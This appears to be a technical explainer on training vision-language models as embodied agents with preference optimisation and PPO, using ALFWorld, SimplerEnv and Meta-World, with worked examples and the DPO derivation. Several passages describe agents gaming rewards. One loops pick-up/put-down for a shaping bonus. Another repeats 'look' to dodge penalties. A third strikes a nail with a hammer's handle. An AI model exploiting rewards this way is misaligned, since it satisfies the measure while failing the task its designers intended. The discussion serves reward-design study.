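# Preference optimisation and PPO for training vision-language models as embodied agents

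## Vision-language models as agents and the two ways to train them further

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Its familiar uses are describing photographs and answering questions about them, but it can also produce commands that a program carries out in a simulated kitchen or on a robot arm. The program then returns a new image, and the model chooses its next command. A model used this way is an embodied agent, which observes a physical or simulated place and acts in it step by step. Researchers who want finer control often train the model further to output motor commands directly, as special tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). They call the result a vision-language-action model (VLA).

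Vision-language models used as agents usually begin by imitating demonstrations, but imitation alone often leaves them unreliable. Two families of methods aim to improve them further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train on pairs of better and worse behaviour, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and related methods train on numerical rewards that the agent receives as it acts. A single household chore can illustrate most of the terms needed to compare them.

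### One step in a simulated kitchen

The chore "put a cool mug in cabinet" comes from ALFWorld, a household simulator. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, define the task as chilling the object in a fridge and then putting it away. Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, print one step of it in full. The model receives a picture of the kitchen and a text description that places the agent at an open cabinet containing a pan, a kettle, an apple and eight other things. It also receives a list of 49 admissible actions, which are those the environment accepts in the present state. Of these, 33 are moves such as "go to fridge 1", 11 take something out of the cabinet, and the other five open, close or inspect.

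The reply has a "thoughts" field, which contains the reasoning that none of the visible things is a mug and that the mug may be in another cabinet or a drawer, and an "action" field, which contains "go to cabinet 2". GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote this reply, which Zhai and colleagues used to train a smaller model. A program extracts the action and passes it to the simulator, which moves the agent and returns a new picture, description and list for the next step. If the reply contains no usable action, the program picks an admissible one at random so that training can continue.

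A robot arm uses the same loop with less text. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) set out to improve OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. The model receives one camera image and an instruction, then outputs a short string of action tokens. Each token sets one component of the movement to one of 256 values. The model writes no thoughts and has no list of admissible actions, so the arm will attempt useless motions as well as useful ones.

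An environment step is one action and the observation that follows it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the first picture to success, failure or the step limit (50 steps in the training runs of Shridhar and colleagues). A trajectory is the record of an episode's observations and actions, and a rollout is an episode that the model runs to collect training data. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a in each situation s a probability, written π(a|s). At the open cabinet, the policy might give "go to cabinet 2" a probability of 0.3 and "go to fridge 1" a probability of 0.1. All the training methods below work by changing these probabilities.

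The environment can attach a reward r to each step. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the only reward is a 1 for success and γ is 0.99. An agent that succeeds on its tenth action then has a return of 0.91, and one that succeeds on its fiftieth has a return of 0.61, so discounting gives the agent a reason to finish in fewer actions.

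### Imitation and compounding errors

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate expert demonstrations by raising the probability of the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. Robotics papers usually call this "behaviour cloning". For ALFWorld, Zhai and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes from GPT-4V, around 45,000 examples. GPT-4V completed only 19.4 per cent of those episodes, so a model that imitated it perfectly would fail about four times in five. The failed episodes appear to have stayed in the data, since there are some 45 examples per episode.

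Even when the demonstrations are flawless, imitation has a problem specific to acting, which is that one mistake can lead the model into situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, the model might put the warm mug down on the counter on its way to the fridge. No demonstrator ever did that, so the training data don't show what to do next, and another mistake becomes more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how much such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a task has T steps and the model errs with probability ε in situations the expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T later ones, so the expected number can reach the order of T²ε. With a 1 per cent error rate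 and 50 steps, the expected number is 0.5 if mistakes don't affect later steps, and the worst-case bound is 25 if they do.

In their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Shridhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training in the text version of ALFWorld. An agent trained on fixed demonstrations succeeded in 10 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 9 per cent in new ones, compared with 19 and 22 per cent for an agent trained with DAgger.

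The T²ε bound is a warning about what can happen, but quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it disappears when training uses the logarithmic loss (the standard one for language models), the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single network serves every step and can represent the expert. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, and does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. If the expert chooses partly at random and rewards can arrive at every step, the worst case is quadratic again.

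It often does happen on robots. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), six imitation methods that predict one action at a time averaged between 0.5 and 9.8 per cent success over 51 manipulation tasks, and the main experiments used policies that predict several actions at once. A low imitation error also does not identify the good policies. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ranked six policies by their error on held-out demonstrations, and the ranking's correlation with success on a real robot averaged only 0.31.

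Both DPO and PPO normally start from an SFT model because they need behaviour worth improving. Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning from scratch, with a reward for completing the goal and an agent that composed its commands token by token. They estimated the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the agent made no meaningful progress. An SFT model mostly writes valid commands and sometimes succeeds, which gives PPO some rewards to learn from. DPO needs a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference that the trained model should stay close to, and it often also uses the SFT model to generate behaviour to compare.

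Liu and colleagues found that imitating just 140 demonstrations before PPO cut the environment steps to convergence by roughly half, while final performance was about the same. Their comparison model had already trained on a large collection of robot data, so the result is not evidence that PPO could work from scratch.

### Rewards, preference pairs and the two methods

A sparse reward is nonzero only when the task succeeds, here when the chilled mug is in the cabinet. It is hard to get wrong, but a forty-step episode yields only one number, which doesn't show which of the forty actions mattered. A shaped reward adds signals for partial progress, such as picking up the mug. Authors use these labels loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, call their reward sparse although it includes small amounts for grasping and holding the right object.

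A preference pair consists of two responses, steps or trajectories, one marked better than the other. For an agent holding a warm mug that it needs to cool, "go to fridge 1" is better than "go to toaster 1". When the pair compares whole episodes, a successful episode is preferred to a failed one. The pair shows which option is better, but not by how much.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) explain in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO treats such pairs as a classification problem. Training makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no rollouts during training.

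PPO alternates between acting and learning. The current model runs new rollouts, and the environment scores them. A separate critic predicts future reward from the current state. The advantage is the difference between the reward that followed and this prediction, and it determines whether an action becomes more or less probable. PPO limits how far each update moves the model, so that one unlucky batch doesn't badly damage it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a similar method that replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of rollouts.

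### Two distinctions that people run together

DPO and PPO usually differ in both the type of feedback they use and the source of their data. DPO usually learns from preferences and is trained offline, on a fixed dataset. PPO usually learns from rewards and is trained online, on data that the current model keeps collecting. The type of feedback and the source of data are separate choices, and all four combinations exist.

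| | Offline: a fixed dataset | Online: the current model keeps collecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences** | DPO on stored pairs of robot trajectories, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues | Iterative DPO: sample new responses from the current model, rank them, train, repeat. Nguyen and colleagues list uses of iterative DPO in visual reasoning |
| **Rewards** | Offline Q-learning: fit a predictor of future reward to logged episodes, then favour the actions it rates highly | PPO on fresh ALFWorld episodes, as in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues |

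DPO and PPO sit on the diagonal of this table, so the usual comparison between them changes both the type of feedback and whether training is offline. Liu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on their robot task. They suggested that sparse rewards made it hard to tell better trajectories from worse ones, and that the stored data differed from what the model encountered when it acted. The first reason concerns the feedback and the second concerns offline training, and we cannot tell from this kind of comparison how much each contributed. The preference labels in that experiment also came from the environment's rewards, so the two types of feedback differed more in form than in information.

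The phrase "preference-based reinforcement learning" is also confusing, because it often means learning a reward model from preferences and then running reinforcement learning, frequently PPO, on that model's scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, works this way in three stages: SFT, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues describe their method as the same process without the reward-model stage, since the environment supplies the rewards. A paper with "preference" in its title may therefore describe a method much closer to PPO than to DPO.

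### The test environments

ALFWorld has six types of household task: moving an object, moving two, examining one under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling one before putting it away. It has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, with 140 tasks in rooms the agent trained in ("seen") and 134 in new rooms ("unseen"). Each task exists both as a text game and as a rendered 3D scene. Shridhar and colleagues' agent solved 40 per cent of seen and 35 per cent of unseen tasks in text, but 19 and 10 per cent in the rendered scenes. Some recent work, such as *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), uses ALFWorld as a text environment, so its scores involve no vision. Zhai and colleagues supply both a picture and a text description, so it is unclear how much their model relies on the picture.

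GymCards, by the same authors, has four non-embodied tasks that test whether a model can read numbers in an image and reason with them. The model must step along a number line, build a formula worth 12 from two cards (EZPoints), build one worth 24 from four cards (Points24), and play blackjack. A perfect score is not always possible, because some Points24 deals have no solution and even the best blackjack player loses many hands.

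SimplerEnv (also known as SIMPLER), by Li and colleagues, simulates two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the smaller WidowX arm, to test policies trained on real data. *GRAPE* (2024), a preference method for VLAs, uses four typical WidowX tasks: putting a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket and a spoon on a towel, and stacking one cube on another. SimplerEnv has two test modes: visual matching, which makes the simulated scene look like the real one, and variant aggregation, which averages over many changes of lighting, texture and background. On the Google Robot tasks, success in simulation correlated with real success at 0.92 under visual matching and 0.78 under variant aggregation, so scores from the two modes should be reported in separate columns. These correlations come from policies trained on real data. They do not cover policies trained by PPO inside a simulator, which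 could exploit the simulator's flaws.

*ManiSkill3* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a robot simulator that runs many scenes in parallel on one graphics processor and reaches more than 30,000 frames per second. It includes four of the SimplerEnv tasks. Tao, Xiang and colleagues trained a cube-picking policy entirely in simulation, and it succeeded 91.6 per cent of the time on a real robot, so simulator training can carry over, at least for a simple task. Liu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and DPO in ManiSkill with a simulated WidowX arm.

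### What the comparisons measure

The success rate is the share of test episodes that end in success. It is noisy when the test set is small. If an agent's true rate is 20 per cent, its score on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points from chance alone. The reported rate also depends on when in training it is measured. Zhai and colleagues report the peak of each training curve, which tends to be higher than the score of a model chosen in advance.

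The number of environment steps measures how much acting a method needed. Environment steps differ from tokens, since one ALFWorld step may take a paragraph of written thoughts, and from the much finer physics steps inside a robot simulator. With large models, environment steps are slow even when the simulator is fast. Zhai and colleagues needed roughly 30 hours for 15,000 steps, or about seven seconds a step.

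Sample efficiency is how much success a method gains per environment step or per labelled example. These two units cannot be converted into each other. PPO's sample use is measured in environment steps, and offline DPO's in preference pairs. Papers on offline DPO may report no environment steps, even though the preference pairs came from episodes run in an environment.

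## Turning what the environment reports into rewards or preference pairs

After each action, ALFWorld returns a new picture, a list of admissible actions, and a report of whether the task is complete and how far it has progressed. A researcher has to write a rule that turns this report into rewards for PPO or pairs for preference training, and a poor rule can leave the model with nothing useful to learn.

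### Two scoring rules for ALFWorld

For PPO, Zhai and colleagues gave each step the reward

r = 50 × [task completed] + 1 × [subgoal reached] − 1 × [action inadmissible]

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A subgoal is an intermediate state on the way to the goal, such as holding the mug.

Jiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TCPO*, later developed a preference method for the same simulator and compared it with PPO. They scored trajectories by

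P = 50 × success − 1 × [action inadmissible]

and preferred the higher-scoring one. They also weighted the scores much as a discount factor weights rewards, to take account of long-term goals.

The two rules have the same weights and share two of their three signals. TCPO trains no separate reward model, but it still needs reward information because it could not rank anything without the success flag and the list of admissible actions. Using it on a real robot would still require a way to detect success. Comparing the two methods in ALFWorld therefore mostly tests two ways to use the same information.

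The second rule has no term for subgoals, which matters when episodes fail. The table scores four invented episodes of the mug task under both rules, without discounting. Success counts as 1 or 0, and the preference score subtracts at most 1 per episode.

| Episode | PPO return | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the mug, chills it and puts it in the cabinet | 52 | 50 |
| Picks up and chills the mug, then runs out of steps | 2 | 0 |
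| The same, but with one inadmissible command | 1 | −1 |
| Writes "look" at every step until time runs out | 0 | 0 |

Both rules score the successful agent far above the others, but they rank the last two rows differently. The PPO reward is higher for the agent that chilled the mug and made one mistake, while the preference score is higher for the agent that did nothing. Jiao and colleagues call the first term a "success rate". If they meant the fraction of goal conditions met, failures would tie less often than they do here.

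### When successes are rare

Suppose a model with a 20 per cent success rate runs 20 episodes of one task. We would expect 4 successes and 16 failures, and pairing every success with every failure would give 4 × 16 = 64 preference pairs. These pairs are much less informative than 64 independent ones would be, because they all come from the same 20 episodes and each success appears in 16 of them. If the task was to fetch a mug and one successful episode included thirty pointless moves before the agent happened to find it, those moves would appear on the preferred side of 16 pairs.

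Jiao and colleagues argue that preference pairs make better use of failed episodes than PPO does, because steps with zero reward give PPO almost no signal. This is right if every episode fails and failures earn nothing, but PPO can learn from failures too once some episodes succeed. With a 20 per cent success rate and a reward of 50 for success, the critic learns to predict a return of about 10 at the start of the task, ignoring discounting and the small reward terms. A failed episode falls about 10 short of that prediction, so PPO makes its actions less probable.

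If the success rate is 2 per cent, the chance that all 20 episodes fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, and neither method then has a success to learn from. The chance of exactly one success is 27 per cent, and that one success gives 19 pairs with the same winner. The model would need 149 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 50 steps per episode and the seven seconds per step that Zhai and colleagues needed, this would take about 15 hours.

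After a batch with no successes, the PPO reward can still teach the model to reach subgoals. Under the preference score, as interpreted in the table, two failures can differ only in whether the agent wrote an inadmissible command. Such pairs teach the agent to write commands the simulator accepts, which helps it explore more of the kitchen but has little to do with the task. For example, one agent might hold the warm mug and write "cool mug 1 with freezer 1", which the simulator rejects because its name for the appliance is "fridge". Another agent might carry the mug to the toaster, which is admissible but doesn't help with the task. The pair would rank the second agent higher. If the preference covers the whole reply, training also makes the first agent's reasoning less probable, although only its choice of noun was wrong.

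"Look" and "inventory" were both admissible at the open cabinet described earlier, so a model can avoid the penalty indefinitely by repeating them. Once every failed episode contains only admissible actions, the failures all get the same score and yield no preference pairs. A researcher can then collect more episodes, start from a better SFT model, choose easier tasks, or find a score that distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

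### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding partial progress is the usual way to make such distinctions, but it can change which behaviour earns the most. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, its reward becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount. For the mug task, Φ might be 0 at the start, 1 when the agent holds the mug and 2 when it holds the chilled mug. With γ = 0.99, picking up the mug earns an extra 0.99, and putting it back down costs 1. Since the second payment comes one step later, it counts for 0.99 × 1, and the two cancel exactly.

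The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Over three steps, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets Φ to zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same holds from any later situation s, because shaping lowers the value of every action available there by Φ(s). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

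A constant shift also preserves the gap in expected return between any two policies, which matters because a large model in a hard environment will rarely find the best policy. Klassen (2016) states in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that policies that are good under the shaped reward are also good under the original one.

The condition about the end of the episode is easy to miss. If the episode times out while the agent is holding a chilled mug and Φ stays at 2, the sum keeps a leftover term, and the agent earns reward for ending there instead of finishing the task.

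Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to the discounted returns of two complete episodes that start from the same situation, so it can't break a tie between two failures when forming preference pairs. To rank the failures by progress, a researcher has to compare the potentials they reached, or compare segments that stop partway through, where the leftover shaping term reflects that progress. Shaping helps PPO by moving the reward closer to the action that earned it, but a ranking of whole episodes discards that timing.

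How much shaping helps depends on the potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that several reinforcement learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive the shaping reward or use Φ to set their initial estimates of how good each action is. On this view, a good potential starts the value estimates closer to their correct values, while a misleading one introduces errors that the learner must correct. The proof covers algorithms that store such estimates for actions, so it offers only intuition for PPO with a neural critic.

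### How agents exploit other bonuses

If a designer leaves out the potential and gives a reward of 1 every time the agent picks up the mug, the agent can collect 1 every second step by repeatedly picking it up and putting it down. With γ = 0.99 and no step limit, this loop has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3, slightly more than the 50 for completing the task immediately. A 50-step limit caps the loop's undiscounted total at 25, so completing the task is better for an agent that knows how. But a model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time can expect only about 1 from the completion reward (0.02 × 50), and it may well discover the loop first. The ALFWorld reward avoids this problem if the program rewards each subgoal only once.

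Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't come from a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best (apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor). Such rewards can still be harmless in a particular task. In the number-line task from GymCards, Zhai and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtract 1 for any move that fails to bring the agent closer. A step away and back loses 1 in total, so the agent gains nothing by looping, and going straight to the target is still best. The designer can check this by hand because the task has only six positions and two actions, but a kitchen has far too many situations to check this way.

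Sparse rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour if the success test is too loose. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail using only the benchmark's sparse reward, and the arm sometimes succeeded by striking the nail with the hammer's handle. The same behaviour can emerge when a language model writes the reward function and the researcher keeps the version that yields the most completed tasks, because that version puts most of its weight on the nail's position.

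### What shaping costs and what it buys

A shaped reward for the mug task depends on where the mug is, whether the agent is holding it and whether it is cold. A simulator stores all of this, but on a real robot it has to be measured. Ni and colleagues used printed markers to locate objects in three of their real-robot tasks, and tracked the corners of a cloth and the ends of a rope by colour. They used those measurements to give the policy the objects' positions, and a hand-written reward would need the same kind of equipment. Each new task also needs its own subgoals, detectors and weights, and someone has to check that the agent can't exploit them.

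Shaping the reward can help a lot. Ni and colleagues compared the Meta-World benchmark's own sparse and dense rewards on seven of its simulated manipulation tasks. Average success was 69.6 per cent with the sparse reward and 99.3 per cent with the dense one. Both rewards gave 100 per cent success on soccer, drawer opening and dial turning, so the difference came from the other four tasks. On peg insertion, success rose from 0 with the sparse reward to 100 per cent with the dense one. Shaping therefore helps most when the agent would almost never succeed by chance, as in the 2 per cent example.

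### Asking a VLM how far the robot has got

Several groups have tried to get dense rewards without this engineering by showing a VLM images from the robot's camera. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has the VLM estimate progress directly. It starts from SPOC, a robot policy trained by imitation, and improves it with PPO on household tasks such as finding a mug and picking it up. A language model first splits the task into subgoals. The VLM then takes two consecutive images and estimates overall progress from 0 to 1. The reward is the amount by which the new estimate exceeds the previous highest, or zero if it doesn't.

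This rule prevents the loop described above, because the agent gets no reward for regaining lost progress. But a single false reading can block later rewards. If the VLM mistakes some other object for the mug and reports 0.9, the agent gets no reward for real progress until the estimate passes 0.9. Yong and colleagues therefore wait until the episode is over, compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours and discard isolated peaks. In the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the filter removes the 0.9.

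To train the critic, they query the VLM only during the first 200,000 of up to 50 million environment steps. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports about five seconds per query for a different VLM. At that speed, 200,000 sequential queries would take under 12 days, and 50 million would take almost eight years. Using the VLM's estimates only early in the critic's training also limits the damage from wrong estimates, because later training on real success can correct them. This approach resembles the initialisation that Wiewiora analysed.

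For the rest of training, PPO receives the sparse success reward plus a small bonus for confidence. With n possible actions, the bonus is the average of −log(n × π(a|s)) over all of them. It is zero when the policy gives every action equal probability and grows as the policy concentrates on a few. An agent can raise the bonus by becoming more confident without getting better at the task, and Yong and colleagues found that weighting it too heavily made performance collapse. They gave task success 100 times as much weight.

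Success at fetching objects rose to 70.7 per cent, from 65.2 per cent with an earlier method that used PPO with sparse rewards alone. On a task absent from the imitation data, finding an object by its use ("something I can sit on"), it rose from 79.7 to 90.1 per cent. The VLM accounts for only part of these gains. With the confidence bonus and no VLM, the figures were 69.2 and 89.7 per cent, and with the VLM and no bonus they were 68.0 and 89.0 per cent. The VLM's clearest effect was to shorten episodes on the fetching task. The method also uses simulator information, since the language model plans its subgoals from a structured description of the whole scene, including things the robot has not yet seen.

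### Reward models learned from a VLM's preferences

The alternative is to ask the VLM which of two images or clips shows more progress, and train a reward model on its answers. The reward model assigns a number to each step. If R(a) and R(b) are the totals for clips a and b, the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that b is preferred to a = 1/(1 + e^−(R(b) − R(a)))

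Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the VLM's answers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the reward model's output as the reward, and the system collects new comparisons as the policy improves.

Three projects from 2026 use this approach, all with a VLM judging the robot and a small separate network controlling it. They train that network with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Their results help assess the quality of the rewards, but they don't show that the same method could train a VLM agent. Runs in one project last about a million environment steps, which would take a VLM agent about 80 days at seven seconds a step.

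Ni and colleagues combine two rewards. A language model writes the first as code, and the system keeps the version that agrees best with the VLM's preferences. This selection is intended to rule out tricks like the hammer handle. The second reward comes from a model trained on the VLM's comparisons of short videos. Together they reached 99.0 per cent on the seven Meta-World tasks, almost equal to the hand-built dense reward. Averaged across the tasks, the code alone reached about 83 per cent and the learned reward alone about 59 per cent. Each run used 150 to 500 labels. On average, a run cost $0.37 in fees and took 2.15 hours, compared with 0.97 hours for the same algorithm without reward learning.

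VLMs often give no preference between images that look alike, so *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict which pairs the VLM will be able to compare, and queries the VLM on those that are also informative. Comparisons are of little use early in training, when the robot's movements are aimless, so SPEAR begins with a rough reward that the VLM writes as code and switches to the one learned from comparisons when progress stalls. SPEAR averaged 88.9 per cent success over six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65.1 per cent for RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that compares randomly chosen images.

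Another baseline, PEBBLE, reached only 51.4 per cent even with labels computed from the simulator's true reward. Accurate labels evidently aren't enough if the robot never produces behaviour worth comparing.

Queries take up most of the running time. In a version without the initial coded reward, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30 per cent success at opening a drawer, and RL-VLM-F needed 1,640, at about 30 seconds each. Queries accounted for roughly 8.4 of SPEAR's 9.1 hours. Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot from scratch to open a drawer, using 720 comparisons and 18,200 steps. Each episode lasted 50 steps, which means a person closed the drawer by hand about 364 times.

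Ghosh and colleagues reduce the number of queries by using a faster labeller, an embedding model that measures how well an image matches a text description. It produces a preference in under 0.009 seconds, about 550 times faster than the VLM, but its rewards alone were too noisy for the robot to learn the tasks. Their method, ROVED, keeps the embedding model's labels that fit the current reward model, reverses those that strongly contradict it, and refers a limited number of the uncertain cases to a more reliable judge, whose answers also improve the embedding model. ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80 per cent fewer queries to the reliable judge, and with 75 to 90 per cent fewer when it started from an embedding model already adapted to a related task. With a VLM as the judge, the reduction was 50 per cent.

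### How often the VLM is wrong

Ni and colleagues checked their VLM's labels against actual task completion. With videos, it chose correctly 51.5 per cent of the time, chose wrongly 15.0 per cent of the time and gave no preference 33.5 per cent of the time. Excluding the cases with no preference, about 23 per cent of the labels were wrong. With still images, it chose correctly less often (41.6 per cent) and wrongly about as often.

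Much depends on how different the two options look. Wu and colleagues took pairs of frames from demonstrations, varied the gap between them, and averaged the results over five VLMs and up to four tasks.

| Frames apart | VLM gives no preference | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

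These figures probably overstate how well the VLMs would do during training, because demonstrations move steadily towards the goal and a half-trained robot doesn't. They also show that the learned reward will be weakest at distinguishing a gripper that almost holds an object from one that does.

Some of the errors come from the order of the images. *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two images is closer to completing a task. At the smallest gap between images, people were right 97.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 71.1 per cent. At the largest, people and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 100 per cent, while GPT-4o reached 79.2. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. One model that Yang and colleagues trained only to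 output the answer scored 80.3 per cent when the later image came second and 9.9 per cent when it came first, so it had mostly learned to pick the second image. Training the model to describe the objects and their positions before answering cut the difference between the two orders to 6.5 points.

A researcher who can't retrain the VLM can ask it to compare each pair in both orders and discard the pairs on which its answers conflict, which doubles the number of queries. Wu and colleagues found that the VLM favoured the later option under their original prompt, so they instead had it analyse each option separately before comparing them.

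## Training on preference pairs over many steps

DPO can train a model on preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method for a model that writes one reply to one prompt. An agent writes dozens of replies, and the environment responds after each one, so the derivation holds only under extra conditions. Comparing two long episodes also reveals little about which action made one better than the other.

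### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose the agent is in situation s, which includes the image, the text and the task. It writes a reply a and earns the reward r(s, a). The aim is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model, π_ref:

maximise the average of r(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

The log-ratio is positive for a reply that is more probable under the model π than under the reference model. Its average over replies generated by π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

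This problem has an exact solution:

π_best(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

The normalising term Z(s) is the sum of π_ref(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) over every possible reply, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z(s) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_best. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_best, so π_best is the best model. For example, if the reference model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and they have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and more than 0.999 when β is 0.1.

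Nobody can compute Z(s) for a language model, because the sum covers every text it could write. DPO gets round this by rearranging the solution to give the reward:

r(s, a) = β log(π_best(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards. The better reply a⁺ and the worse reply a⁻ answer the same situation, so β log Z(s) appears in both rewards and cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, π, in place of π_best. This leaves the margin

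m = β [log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))]

and the loss −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded preference. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Take one pair partway through training. The better reply is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the worse reply about 0.37 times as probable, so the log-ratios are +2 and −1. With β = 0.1,

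margin = 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3

loss = −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55

gradient weight = σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43

The gradient weight, multiplied by β, sets how strongly this pair raises the probability of the better reply and lowers that of the worse one. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weight. Because β is only 0.1, the weight shrinks slowly, and the log-ratios would have to differ by about 29 before it fell to 0.05.

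The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −5 and −8 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, even though the better reply is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

### Trajectories and the normalising term

To apply DPO to whole episodes, we need the probability of a trajectory:

P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

The P factors describe the environment, such as where the mug starts and whether the fridge opens. They are the same whichever model chose the actions, so they cancel when the trajectory's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio of a trajectory is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its actions. A researcher can compute it from a stored episode without knowing how the simulator works.

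The trajectory-wise loss in *GRAPE* replaces the single log-ratio in the margin with this sum. The sum should cover only what the model wrote, so *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a method for agents that call tools and operate on-screen interfaces, counts the action tokens and leaves out those that describe the state.

The normalising term is harder to remove, because the value of an action now depends on what can follow it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the case in which the environment always responds to the same action in the same way. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect to earn from situation s onwards, after paying the β price for leaving the reference model. For the best policy, each step from s to s′ satisfies

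β log(π_best(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as potential-based shaping, with V as the potential and no discount. Adding up the steps of a complete episode cancels all the intermediate values in the same way:

β × (sum of log-ratios) = total reward − V(s₀)

V(s₀) plays the same role here as β log Z(s) did for a single reply. It cancels only if both trajectories start from the same situation.

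Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. In one kitchen the mug is on the counter and V(s₀) is 0.9, while in another it is in a drawer and V(s₀) is 0.2. The actions in a successful attempt in the easy kitchen should receive a total credit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and those in a failed attempt in the hard kitchen should receive 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, a gap of 0.3. A loss that leaves out V(s₀) uses a gap of 1, so it credits the agent's actions with 0.7 that came from the position of the mug.

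In a simulator, the researcher can reset the scene and repeat the instruction so that both attempts in a pair start under the same conditions. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back between attempts. *GRAPE* defines its pairs as trajectories from the same initial state.

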